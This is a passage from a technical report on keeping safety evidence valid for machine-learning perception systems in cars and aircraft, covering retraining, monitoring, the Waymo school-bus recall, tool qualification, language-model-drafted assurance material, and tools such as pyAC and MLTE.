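The team can keep the old model, collect more dusk images and retrain, or remove dusk from the ODD. Whichever it chooses, it should keep the corrected labels. If it retrains several times and picks the version that passes at dusk, it needs new encounters for the final check.

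### Frozen models and change plans

Freezing a model's weights avoids most of the work of keeping evidence valid. The draft aviation rules require frozen weights because they exclude learning in service. But roads and airports change, so a frozen model eventually has to be replaced.

A developer can agree with the regulator in advance on which changes it may make, as the US Food and Drug Administration allows for medical devices. The manufacturer describes the planned modifications, the tests each must pass and the likely effects, and doesn't have to apply again for a change that stays within the plan. The agency has authorised devices on this basis, which shows that the approach is practical but not that it keeps patients safer.

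A plan for the pedestrian detector might permit retraining on corrected labels with the same network design and ODD, provided that performance does not fall below 90 per cent or drop by more than one percentage point in any lighting condition. The new model would have automatically failed these criteria. A US car maker, which certifies its own vehicles, could adopt such a plan as an internal rule, though nobody outside the company would enforce it.

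It is hard to decide which changes are too large for the plan. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), on robots and other physical systems, suggests targeted regression tests for minor changes, and a renewed evaluation of the system only when its body, physical authority, exposure to hazards or core behaviour changes. It also lists changes that a team watching only the model would miss, such as sensor recalibration, new firmware and new kinds of user.

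### Regression tests by condition

A regression test for a learned component should compare the old and new models on each condition that matters for safety, and an improvement in one condition should not offset a loss in another. *From Proxy Learning to Driving Decisions* (Wu, 2026) applies this rule to software that proposes several paths for a car and picks one. Over 12,146 recorded driving scenes, the total scores of two versions agreed to three significant digits, although several critical components of the score had fallen.

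Results on small test sets were also misleading. One candidate improved the score on the first 512 scenes by 0.009, with a 95 per cent interval that excluded zero, but the interval included zero on 2,048 scenes and on the full set. Wu then screened 432 configurations, requiring each to improve the score on both halves of the validation data with two random seeds, and none did. The study covers only one planner and one benchmark, but a team that had stopped at 512 scenes would have released a change that might not improve the planner.

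Testing more conditions produces more false warnings. If a team compares two equally good sign classifiers on all 1,296 combinations of conditions, and flags any difference that chance would produce one time in 20, it can expect about 65 false warnings. It is better to choose a few conditions from the hazard analysis before training starts, and treat the other comparisons as leads to investigate.

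### Running the new model silently

A car maker can install the new model on working cars without connecting it to the brakes, which engineers often call shadow mode. Both models receive the same images, the old one stays in control, and the car saves the images for which their outputs differ. If the outputs differ on one image in 1,000, people need to label only 1,000 images out of a million.

Comparing the two models on recordings misses any mistake they both make. It also works better for detection than for driving decisions. If the new model would have braked two seconds earlier, the recording cannot show what the driver behind would have done. Car makers have published little about how many faults the method catches.

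### Updating the assurance case from the pipeline

Under UL 4600, an argument is valid if evidence supports every claim and the evidence itself is valid, according to *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026). After retraining, results from the old weights are no longer valid evidence, so somebody has to find and replace them.

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) divides this work between tools and people. In a GSN diagram, engineers mark the claims whose evidence will need renewal. When the system changes, tools rerun the checks that take little effort, and people handle the complex or high-impact claims. For the pedestrian detector, the pipeline could insert the new test results and mark the dusk claim as unsupported, but a person should decide whether to remove dusk from the ODD. A pipeline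 can also keep repeating a test that is no longer relevant, and every box in the diagram will still look up to date.

Few teams seem to have the whole process working. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of tools for running ML in production. It describes drift monitors, audit logs and automatic checks that block a release, but these rarely connect to each other or to a person responsible for acting on them. Many of the studies propose an architecture or a prototype, and fewer test one in realistic production.

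### Monitoring after release

Evidence can also become invalid while the model stays the same. Data drift is a change in the inputs, as when electric scooters become common on a road where the training images show none. In concept drift, the right answer changes, for example because a city introduces a new traffic sign. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) recommends monitoring inputs and outputs for departures from the behaviour established in training.

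Arshadizadeh and colleagues measure data drift with the Wasserstein distance, roughly the smallest average change needed to turn one set of values into another. If every pixel becomes 10 units darker, the distance in brightness is 10. The measure needs no labels, so it can run constantly, but it does not show whether the network still gives correct answers on the darker images.

UL 4600 therefore also calls for safety performance indicators, measurements with a threshold tied to a claim in the safety case. For the motorway network, the claim is at most one sustained false alarm per 1,000 hours, and the indicator counts such alarms across the fleet. At exactly that rate, 10,000 hours of driving would produce ten alarms on average, and the chance of 18 or more would be below 2 per cent. If the fleet records 18 in that time, the team should assume the claim is false, even if nobody has crashed.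 *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) treats breached thresholds as a reason to update the safety argument before an unreasonable risk develops.

Engineers then have to trace the event back to a requirement. Suppose a car fails to brake for someone pushing a wheelbarrow. They retrieve the images and the exact software version, replay the encounter to confirm the failure, and follow the trace links back to the labels and requirements. If those cover people with wheelbarrows, the network has failed to learn to recognise them. If the labelling guide told annotators to skip people partly hidden by objects, the fault is in the guide. If nobody ever considered the case, the requirement is incomplete, and retraining on this one recording would still leave people pushing prams and shopping trolleys uncovered. Whatever the cause, engineers should add the recording to the regression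 tests.

### The Waymo school-bus recall

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, wrote in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) that monitoring shows whether its cars meet the metrics used to approve them. A 2025 recall tested that process. Waymo described the recall in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator.

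| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Waymo produces a software release with a changed method of predicting what other road users intend |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys it broadly |
| 22 September | A car slows for a school bus, then drives on before the bus retracts its stop arm |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such events and find the cause |
| 30 October | A safety committee decides on a fix outside the normal release schedule |
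| 5–17 November | All affected cars receive the fix |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |

The cars already had a feature to keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses, and it had not caused this behaviour before. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a bus could classify itself as being in the bus's way and drive on. Waymo reported no collisions and 12 related traffic citations.

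A change impact analysis limited to the edited component would have missed this, because the feature that moved the car had not changed. Engineers would have needed to list every function that uses the predictions and retest each one. Waymo did not say whether the prediction method is a trained model, but the same thing could happen either way.

Ordinary test driving would probably have missed the fault too. NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October, prompted by media reports. Its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) put the fleet's driving at the time at about two million miles a week. The 12 citations cover seven weeks, so there was roughly one per million miles. Running a set of simulated school-bus encounters for every release would be a far cheaper way to look for the fault.

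Waymo validated the fix before deploying it, but the violations continued. A school district official told CBS News that by 1 December the company had received its 20th citation of the school year in Austin, Texas (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). The district had asked Waymo to stop operating while pupils boarded and left buses, which would have narrowed the ODD until the fix was shown to work, but the company refused.

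A later incident had a cause outside the software. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car stopped for a school bus on 12 January 2026 and asked a remote assistant whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. A requirement to stay stopped for school buses therefore applies to the assistants and their training as well as to the code.

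In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, as The Straits Times reported in *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

The company's cars also repeated an earlier failure on freeways. Waymo recalled them earlier in 2026 for entering construction zones and resumed freeway service that summer, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. After cars again entered closed lanes, California barred them from its freeways. This time Waymo did narrow the ODD by halting freeway driving across the United States while it worked on another fix.

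## Deciding when a development tool can be trusted

A team that retests its detector after every change depends on the program that runs the tests. If that program silently skips the dusk images, the team may release a model that misses pedestrians at dusk, with a test report that shows no failures. Tools can also introduce errors. A compiler, which translates source code into instructions for the processor, can put a mistake into a program whose source code is correct.

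Aircraft and car makers guard against both problems through tool qualification, which means showing that engineers can rely on a tool in work where they would not otherwise notice its errors. The American trade body AIA says the aim is to assure that a tool performs a process as well as a person would.

Most tools never need to be qualified. According to *FTP1055 Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), a paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group for the DO-178C family of standards, even compilers usually go unqualified because the team tests the compiled program anyway. Many tool errors are also harmless. For example, if a code generator crashes or writes code that doesn't compile, there is no program to install.

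### Aviation's three criteria and five levels

Under DO-178C, a tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. Three criteria, together with the level of the airborne software, determine the tool qualification level (TQL). The companion standard DO-330 sets out the work for each TQL.

| What the tool does | Example | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
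|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1: produces part of the airborne software, so it could insert an error | A generator that writes source code from diagrams | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2: automates a check, and the team uses the result to drop or reduce another step as well | A proof tool whose results replace some tests | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3: automates a check, and could miss an error | A program that compares source code with the coding rules | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

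TQL-1 has 76 objectives and TQL-5 has 14. At TQL-5, the team needs no evidence of how the tool's maker developed it. At TQL-4, somebody must also describe all the tool's functions and verify that it performs them as described.

The consultant Frédéric Pothon (2013) explains in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* why criterion 2 is stricter for the most critical software. DO-178C relies on several checks in a row, each of which may catch what another missed, so a team that drops one has to be more confident in the tool that replaces it.

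*A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021) notes that a tool is qualified for a specific application, not once for every project, and that the user is fully responsible for the qualification. The supplier can help by providing a qualification kit, with items such as the tool's requirements, user instructions, error messages and test reports. The Forum for Aeronautical Software adds that, for every tool qualification level except TQL-5, the tools used to build or verify the tool may need qualification unless somebody checks their output.

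### The car industry's three confidence levels

ISO 26262 starts with whether a fault in the tool could introduce an error into a safety-related part of the car or fail to detect one. If it could, engineers judge how likely they are to prevent or catch the fault. The answers give a tool confidence level (TCL):

| Could the tool cause or miss an error? | Chance of preventing or catching it | Level |
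|---|---|---|
| No | Not needed | TCL1 |
| Yes | High | TCL1 |
| Yes | Medium | TCL2 |
| Yes | Low | TCL3 |

The numbering runs the opposite way to aviation's. TCL1 requires no qualification, whereas TQL-1 requires the most.

For TCL2 and TCL3, the standard offers four methods: using evidence from earlier use, assessing how the maker developed the tool, testing the tool, and developing the tool under a safety standard. Its recommendations depend on the ASIL. At TCL3, it most strongly recommends the first two methods for ASIL A and B and the last two for ASIL C and D.

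In the automotive method, engineers can take partial checking into account by rating the chance of catching a fault as medium. The aviation method is closer to a yes-or-no decision about whether the team has verified the tool's output.

### Five tools from an ML project

The table applies both methods to five tools used to develop an image detector. Neither standard rates particular products, so the ratings are judgements. If nothing checks their output, all five tools could be classified as TCL3 for use in a car.

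| Tool | Possible fault | Aviation at Level C, output unchecked | Independent check | Cars, with that check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling tool | Saves every box ten pixels too far left | No criterion clearly fits | People relabel a sample with another tool | TCL2 |
| Training framework | Changes some weights by the wrong amount | TQL-3 | Tests on new data, which catch only common faults | TCL2 |
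| Experiment tracker | Attaches scores to the wrong weights | None if it is only a notebook | Separate fingerprints of the files | TCL1 |
| Model converter | Translates an operation wrongly | TQL-3 | Comparison of the two models' answers | TCL1 |
| Test harness | Skips some images | TQL-5 | A second, separately written scoring program | TCL1 |

The experiment tracker is the easiest case. The team can use a program independent of the tracker to calculate a fingerprint for the weights it tests and another for the weights it installs. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file's contents that in practice changes whenever the file does. If the two fingerprints match, the tracker has not mixed up the files.

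Sampling works less well for the labelling tool. If the tool draws every box ten pixels off, the network learns the shift, and the scores look fine because the test labels contain it too. Anyone who relabels a few images will notice the shift, but rare errors take far more checking. By the 3/*n* rule, the team would have to check about 30,000 labels without finding an error to support a claim that the tool spoils no more than one in 10,000.

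For the model converter, the team can compare the trained and installed models on many inputs, as Valot and colleagues did for their helicopter networks. *Dissimilar tools* (Pothon, 2015) describes what makes such a check independent. Different people should develop the checking tool, or it should use a different technical method. In either case, it must not share libraries with the tool it checks. Two tools written in the same language may not be independent either, because they rely on the same compiler or interpreter. A comparison script that uses the converter's own arithmetic library could therefore repeat the converter's mistake.

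Checking the output also earns less credit than qualifying the tool. According to Pothon, a team with a qualified code generator may be able to skip some tests of the generated code. With an unqualified generator, the team must run all the tests, even if it has verified the code.

Reading a test harness's report does not check the harness itself. The Forum's paper says that for tools of this kind, verification has to confirm the activity that the tool automates. Somebody therefore has to score the same outputs again, using code written from the definition of the score and not copied from the harness. Such a program might well have exposed the padding values that Huo and colleagues later found in their averages. Sridhar and colleagues propose a certification score that counts the percentage of automated checks passed, so a faulty check that passes everything would raise the score.

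### Why the training framework is different

Engineers can define the correct output of a compiler for every valid program. A training framework, however, can minimise the training error perfectly and still produce a network that recognises an airport's signs by the building behind them. Qualifying the framework would show that it does its arithmetic correctly, but not that the network recognises the signs themselves.

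Verifying the output is not enough either, because nobody can check the weights by reading them and, as Dmitriev and colleagues point out, tests can only help with some of the objectives that a review would normally meet. The held-out test set exposes any fault in the framework, data or settings that noticeably lowers performance, but not one that causes a single error in a million images.

That is tolerable at Level D, where a few thousand trials are enough. At higher levels, the team would have trouble both qualifying the framework and verifying its output. Frameworks depend on many libraries, often including closed-source ones from the processor maker, and a team seeking TQL-3 would have to account for those too.

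The existing criteria also fit ML projects awkwardly. Criterion 1 covers tools whose output becomes part of the airborne software, but training labels do not become part of it. *Tool Qualification Aspects in ML-Based Airborne Systems Development* (Dmitriev, Kaakai et al., 2023) compares ML workflows with DO-330 and with DO-200B, aviation's standard for processing aeronautical data. It proposes extending the criteria to tools that manage data and train models, and using qualification to compensate for some of the verification that ML makes impossible. This is sensible for data tools, because engineers can define their correct output. For example, a program that splits the data must put all the frames of one video in the same set. For training tools, qualification can rule out one source of error, but it cannot make up for the missing link between weights and requirements.

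In a September 2026 paper for aviation directors from Asia and the Pacific, EASA applied the older principle to AI-based tools used by the organisations it approves. A tool may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify its output. If they rely on the output in safety-related work without that verification, they should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. Full and independent verification is hard to achieve with language models.

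### Language models that draft assurance material

A language model can draft requirements, propose trace links or write a safety argument in minutes. The Forum's paper lists requirements among the outputs that criterion 1 covers. If a team used a model to draft Level A software requirements and nobody verified them, the model would need to meet all 76 objectives of TQL-1. These extend to how the tool was developed, and it is hard to see how the supplier of a large language model could meet them, so the team has to verify the drafts.

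Published figures give limited guidance on how often the drafts are wrong. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) reviews studies of AI-generated design files and finds that they mostly measure geometry or whether a generated script runs, but a script can run perfectly and still describe the wrong part. An error rate also applies only to the model configuration and kind of input it was measured on. By the 3/*n* rule, a team needs about 300 independently checked trace links with no errors to claim that at most 1 per cent of proposed links are wrong, and it needs a new set after every model update.

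A human reviewer may not be an independent check on a model's work. Suppose a model drafts requirements for the fuel pump that correctly cover when to start it, how long to wait and when to stop, but omit what to do if the gauge reading is invalid. A reviewer who only checks that each sentence is correct will approve the draft. An independent reviewer would use the hazard analysis to list what the requirements must cover before reading the draft.

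People also tend to defer to automation. Tan cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that this affects experts as well as beginners and that training alone does not prevent it. In a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, explanations from an AI made people more likely to accept its recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were correct. A fluent safety argument may have the same effect, because it is a long explanation of why its conclusion is right. A reviewer's signature shows who accepted the argument, but not that anyone looked for errors in it.

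A team can estimate what share of errors a reviewer misses by planting known errors in a set of drafts. If it plants 20 and the reviewer finds 12, perhaps 40 per cent of similar errors get through. The team should then change how it reviews before it relies on the reviews as evidence.

Using a second language model to check the first provides less assurance than it appears to, because the two may make the same mistakes. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that their errors were substantially correlated. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies, so choosing a checker from another company does not make it independent.

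### Tan's framework for dividing the work

Tan proposes deciding, for each small unit of engineering work, whether AI takes part and how the team accepts the result. The framework has six arrangements. The examples in the last column are not Tan's.

| Arrangement | How the team accepts the result | Possible use in assurance |
|---|---|---|
| AI output with a fixed check | A program tests it against a rule the team has approved | Confirming that every requirement links to a test |
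| AI output with a statistical threshold | The team sets the threshold using cases with known answers | Sorting thousands of similar problem reports |
| AI draft with a human decision | An authorised person accepts or rejects it | A software requirement |
| Human work with AI advice | An authorised person produces the result | The argument that the evidence is sufficient |
| Established tool | The team runs it as before, without AI | Measuring code coverage |
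| No AI | People do the work and record why AI takes no part | Rating the severity of a hazard |

The team also records the evidence each arrangement needs and what happens if that evidence is insufficient. The framework makes explicit that even a fixed check has a weakness, because the checking program may apply its rule perfectly while the rule misses part of the original requirement. For example, a rule that every requirement must link to a test would accept a test of the wrong thing.

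Tan tried the framework on the structural analysis of part of a wing, divided into 17 units. A language model wrote a program that generated the part's shape, and the result passed all 23 fixed checks at the first attempt. Conventional software then calculated the stresses, which were within limits. Engineers normally repeat such a calculation on a finer grid to see whether the answer settles, but here there was too little evidence that it had. The stress result therefore went to an engineer for judgement instead of counting as a pass, as required by rules fixed before the run.

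A good process should treat a favourable but weakly supported number this way. But Tan designed and ran the demonstration, and does not claim that it shows structural safety or saves time. One successful program also provides almost no information about how often later programs would fail.

### What this requires of tool makers

Tool makers need to offer fixed versions that a team can keep for years. EASA's guidance on DO-178C lists a new tool version among the changes that a change impact analysis must cover. A team cannot do that analysis if a supplier updates a language model on its own servers without telling the team.

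Each version also needs a public list of known defects, specific enough for users to tell whether they are affected. An entry for an export bug, for example, should name the operation, the number format and the affected versions, not just "Fixed a bug in export", so that teams can check models they have already exported.

A development tool should produce the same output from the same input, version and settings, so that an engineer can reproduce a failure. If the tool's maker can't guarantee this, as with some training on graphics processors, the tool should store the output and everything used to produce it. A reproducible output can still be wrong. For example, a converter with a rounding error will make the same error every time.

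The largest reduction in qualification work comes from putting the checking into a small, separate program. Pothon describes a Level A project that leaves its code generator unqualified and qualifies only the tools that check the generated code. The project then has to meet the 14 objectives of TQL-5 instead of the 76 of TQL-1. This is Pothon's own view, since members of the Forum disagreed about the topic and dropped it. The checking tools cover only some of the objectives for source code, so people still have to review the rest and run all the tests.

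An ML tool could follow the same design. A language model might propose trace links. A short conventional program would reject any link to a requirement or test that doesn't exist, list requirements with no test, and count a link only after a named engineer has accepted it. The maker could replace the language model every few months without changing that program.

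## What machine-learning teams need the tools to do

A program that rejects broken trace links is useful only if people give it links to check, and the people who could do so tend to work in different tools. Safety engineers are responsible for the safety argument for the whole car or aircraft. They decide how often a detector may miss a pedestrian, and many draw the assurance case in dedicated software. Data scientists produce most of the evidence about the model, usually in Python and notebooks. Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) observe in *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* that data scientists seldom know the safety engineers' tools.

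When a notebook is not connected to the assurance case, somebody has to copy a result such as "94 per cent at dusk" from one to the other by hand. If the copy leaves out the model version, the test set and the scoring code, a safety engineer cannot tell after the next retraining that the figure is out of date.

### What practitioners report

Most of the recent interviews come from companies that make cars or supply car makers, many of them in Sweden. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers. They use "requirements debt" for requirements that a team has left vague, incomplete or out of date and will have to fix later. The main cause they describe is that models change faster than the documents. For example, engineers may extend a detector to also predict where a cyclist is heading without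 writing down how accurate the prediction must be, which leaves testers with no limit to test against.

One interviewee said that countries had started to adapt the tests of Euro NCAP, Europe's car-safety rating programme, so a team may have to maintain several versions of one requirement. Saeeda and Abraham recommend versioned links between data, models and requirements, and a list of tests that the team still has to repeat. Their evidence for particular kinds of debt is weaker, because many of the quotations from which they infer it describe only changing technology, including a remark about quantum computers.

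An ML engineer in the same study said a drop in performance is acceptable if "it is justified by an improvement somewhere else that may be more important". That is a normal way to choose between models, but it breaks the rule that a gain in one safety-related condition should not offset a loss in another. A safety engineer needs to see the loss before anyone releases the model.

Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*, asked ten people at one car maker about data leakage, which means testing a model on data too similar to its training data. All six who worked on data and models had experienced it. One had pooled the images from several vehicles and split them at random, 70 per cent for training and 30 per cent for validation. Another found that the same place had been recorded from opposite directions, so the two sets of images showed the same scene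 with different pixels.

The two system designers and two verification engineers had never come across leakage in their own work. One designer did not consider it because designing the architecture did not require it. Participants who had encountered leakage in industry said they caught it in early trials, well before production. This is only partly reassuring, because participants could not report leaks they had not noticed.

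The teams wanted an automatic similarity check before new images enter a dataset, a common rule for splitting data, reports on changes to datasets, and an evaluation set that nobody may alter. Some already use CLIP, a pretrained network that turns each image into a list of numbers. Similar images get similar lists, so a program can look for near-duplicates by measuring the distance between their lists.

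Labelling instructions also cause problems. In one of 19 interviews for *RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025), an interviewee called the way teams define these instructions "mostly an ad hoc process". Annotators sometimes did not know why they were labelling something, and supervisors changed labels because they interpreted the instructions differently. Some teams could not say whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. The study lists missing version control as a problem but also describes version-controlled guidelines as current practice, so companies evidently differ.

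A team's budget limits what better tools can fix. Interviewees said that free labelling tools could not handle 3D or lidar data, and one estimated that correcting errors caused by budget cuts cost three times as much as labelling the data properly would have. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), which appears to draw on the same interviews, sorts labelling errors into types. Practitioners who reviewed these types found them useful for tracing the causes of errors and checking suppliers' work.

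Two other studies suggest that a tool should not depend on having finished requirements at the start of a project. The practitioners in *Requirements and software engineering for automotive perception systems* (2024) had difficulty specifying requirements up front and often relied on scenarios. Saeeda, Rohacova and colleagues studied how companies exchange requirements for perception systems and suggested a shared language and a reference architecture.

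The survey evidence is broader but weaker. In *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components*, Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues (2026) asked 22 practitioners, not specifically from the car or aviation industries, which properties they "do (or should)" test. Accuracy and related measures made up about 19 per cent of the answers, and latency, bias and the quality of the model's inferences made up about 6 per cent each. Lewis and colleagues call this an "overwhelming dominance" of accuracy, which is too strong for about a fifth of the answers. Because of the question's wording, the answers also don't distinguish what practitioners test from what they think they should test.

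The published evidence for aviation comes more from case studies than from interviews. Sridhar and colleagues put the model and data for their vehicle detector under version control but had no structured way to handle updates after certification.

### A functional specification

These needs, together with the records that assurance calls for, lead to seven functions.

1. Store requirements beside the code. Each requirement is a text file in the training code's repository, with an identifier, a version and a link to its hazard. Anyone who lowers a limit from 90 to 85 per cent then has to submit the change for review, as they would a change to the code.

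2. Link requirements to subsets of the data. A requirement about dusk should lead to the test images tagged "dusk" in a fixed version of the dataset. DataTrace made such links for simulated runway signs. The tool should also count combinations of tags and refuse test images that nearly duplicate training images.

3. Attach a pass limit to every test. The limit should allow for chance. Suppose a detector must find 90 per cent of pedestrians at dusk and finds 455 out of 500, or 91 per cent. A detector slightly below the limit would do that well about one time in four. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is at least 90 per cent, the team needs 462 out of 500.

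4. Capture evidence automatically, with exact versions. Every test run should save fingerprints of the weights, data and scoring code, the library versions, and the result for each encounter. The tool must keep failed runs as well, or a team could repeat a test ten times and file only the best result.

5. Warn when evidence goes stale. If somebody changes an item that a result depends on, the tool marks the result and every claim above it. An engineer may clear the warning with a written reason, because correcting a spelling mistake in the labelling guide shouldn't force the team to repeat a month of tests.

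6. Record review and sign-off. The tool stores who accepted or rejected the evidence, in what role, and for which versions. If the evidence changes, the approval lapses.

7. Export everything for an assessor. The assessor should be able to follow a claim to its evidence without installing the team's software or asking for an account. Nirujan and colleagues describe pipelines that export the results of automatic checks in OSCAL, a machine-readable format designed for security controls. An assessor will also want a document that people can read.

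A team that cannot implement all seven should start with automatic capture. People can add missing links later, but if nobody recorded which weights produced a score, they may never find out.

### Three families of tools

Requirements managers such as IBM's DOORS are the established choice in both industries. They store numbered requirements, links and approvals, and can mark a link as suspect when the text at either end changes. Assurance-case editors such as ASCE, Astah GSN and safeTbox store the argument. Jöckel and colleagues say that some of these editors run on proprietary platforms and take expertise to use. The AMLAS Tool offers more guidance by supplying the York group's argument patterns for users to fill in.

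ML teams already have the second family of tools, those for experiments and data. *MLTEing Models* (Maffey, Dotterrer and colleagues, 2023) compared several and found that the trackers MLflow and Weights & Biases record experiments but do not connect a score to the whole system's requirements. It found that Deepchecks, a library of ready-made checks, does not tie its results to requirements either. A team can label a training run "R-31", but the tracker stores the label only as text, so it won't warn anyone when requirement R-31 changes.

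The third family, which includes the free tools Doorstop, StrictDoc and Sphinx-Needs, stores requirements as plain text in Git. Doorstop gives each requirement its own small file and saves a fingerprint of the text at its last review, so it can detect later changes. ML engineers can edit these files with the programs they use for code. However, teams usually keep datasets and weights outside Git, so they have to build the links between these and the requirements themselves.

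The ratings below are judgements about typical products, and an organisation can extend any of them.

| Function | Requirements and assurance-case tools | Experiment and data tools | Plain-text requirements tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements beside the code | No, usually in a separate database | No proper place for requirements | Yes |
| Links to data subsets | Typed references | Dataset versions, without the requirement they serve | Typed references |
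| Tests with pass limits | Limits as text; the tests run elsewhere | Yes, but without links to requirements | Links to tests that run elsewhere |
| Evidence with exact versions | Mostly attached by hand | Yes | For code, but seldom for data and weights |
| Stale-evidence warnings | When a requirement changes | Rarely | When a requirement changes, in some tools |
| Review and sign-off | Yes | Some hold a model until somebody approves it | Through Git's code review |
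| Export for an assessor | Yes | Scores and charts | Documents, and exchange files from some tools |

None of the three families of tools reliably warns a safety engineer that new weights have invalidated an old result. For a small team, the cheapest remedy is probably to keep requirements in plain text, keep using the tracker, and write a short script that compares the fingerprints recorded for each result with those of the current model. A supplier whose customer insists on DOORS can exchange requirements through ReqIF, a standard file format that tools such as StrictDoc can write.

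### pyAC, an assurance case in notebooks

Jöckel and colleagues built pyAC so that data scientists could produce assurance evidence without learning another program in depth. Five of the eleven researchers work at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering in Germany, and the others come from York and two companies. The framework has three kinds of element, each with its own notebook:

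- A claim, as in any assurance case, either splits into smaller claims or points to evidence.
- A measure is a type of action that can support a claim, such as finding and correcting wrong labels.
- A blueprint gives step-by-step instructions, with code, for carrying out a measure in one particular way. Once a data scientist has run it on a project's data, the completed notebook is the evidence.

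The published example concerns test images of traffic signs. Its main claim is that the team has reduced defects in the test data as far as is reasonably practicable. This claim has three parts: the team did not use the data to develop the model, the data represents the conditions of use, and the labels are correct.

The blueprint checks labels with confident learning, a method that looks for images where a model confidently predicts a different label. If annotators marked a sign as a 60 km/h limit and the model predicts 80 with very high confidence, the image goes on a list for a person to check. The data scientist corrects the real mistakes and writes a conclusion. pyAC saves the conclusion with the data and model versions and a justification for the method. It can also export the notebook as a web page or PDF for an assessor.

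A team that uses the model under test to choose which labels to recheck should also check a random sample of labels, a precaution the example does not mention. Otherwise, the team will find wrong labels that counted against the model but miss those where the model made the same mistake as the annotator, and these mistakes will still count as correct answers.

pyAC can share work with an assurance-case editor in two ways. In one, the safety engineer breaks the argument down completely, and the data scientist only supplies evidence for the smallest claims. In the other, the safety engineer hands over a broader claim, such as "the test data is good enough", and the data scientist breaks it down in pyAC. Data scientists probably know better what can go wrong with a dataset, so the second arrangement may produce a better argument, provided that a safety engineer reviews it against the hazards.

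The framework provides several of the seven functions, but not strictly enough. The example identifies the version of the data and model by the label "v2023-07", which two different files could share. Because a notebook's saved results can be out of date, pyAC would also need to rerun each notebook from top to bottom before saving it as evidence.

Jöckel and colleagues demonstrated pyAC on only this part of an assurance case, and they left blank how many labels it flagged and how many were wrong. They reasonably expect familiar tools to make the work more effective, but they have not tested this and report no user study.

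### MLTE, from negotiation to report

Machine Learning Test and Evaluation (MLTE, pronounced "melt") is a process and a free Python package that the US Army's AI Integration Center developed with Carnegie Mellon University. The process begins with a meeting, and Maffey and colleagues describe a typical problem that makes it necessary. A data scientist may deliver a model that is accurate enough but too slow for the product, because nobody mentioned the time limit.

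Developers, system owners and other stakeholders record what they agree on a form that MLTE calls the Negotiation Card. It covers the system's goals, the risks of false positives and false negatives, the source and labelling of each dataset, and the computer that will run the model. It also breaks each system requirement into parts. For the pedestrian detector, they might be:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
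| System quality | Functional correctness |
| Stimulus | An image of a pedestrian |
| Source | The front camera |
| Environment | Dusk, on a road within the ODD |
| Response | The detector reports the pedestrian |
| Response measure | In at least 90 per cent of encounters |

Software architects call this a quality attribute scenario. *Using Quality Attribute Scenarios for ML Model Test Case Generation* (Brower-Sinning, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) applies it to models because ML testing often neglects the needs of the surrounding system. People using the form have to replace "works at dusk" with something testable, but the resulting requirement can still be poor. One of MLTE's own examples requires a model to identify flowers in blurry pictures at the same rate as in sharp ones. It doesn't state how blurry the pictures are or how large a difference is acceptable, and a tolerance is needed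 because two test scores will seldom match exactly.

The team first tests whether the model beats an agreed baseline, such as human accuracy. It then negotiates again and writes tests for the remaining requirements, such as speed, memory and robustness. According to MLTE's user guide, each test has an identifier, a goal, a link to a scenario, a pass limit and a way to measure the result. MLTE runs the tests, saves the results, compares them with the limits and generates a report that also draws on the Negotiation Card. Teams can reuse tests from MLTE's catalogue and add their own.

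The catalogue follows the quality model that Lewis and colleagues published in 2026, which lists 30 properties that engineers can test on the ML component itself. They left out properties such as co-existence, which means sharing a computer without disturbing other programs. Engineers can test co-existence only on the complete system, but requiring it may lead to a memory limit for the component, which the ML team can test. This is a practical way to divide the work between system engineers and data scientists.

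A team that needs assurance evidence would have to tighten MLTE in three places:

- The pass limit in the guide's sample test is a plain score of 0.98. A model passes with 49 correct answers out of 50 just as it does with 49,000 out of 50,000.
- The model's name and version can be any text, so the team should put a fingerprint of the weights there.
- A script can set the user's name without a password when it saves to a local store, so the name alone is too weak for a sign-off.

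MLTE's stored tests make it easier to repeat the checks on a new model, but its published workflow has no step that marks old results as out of date.

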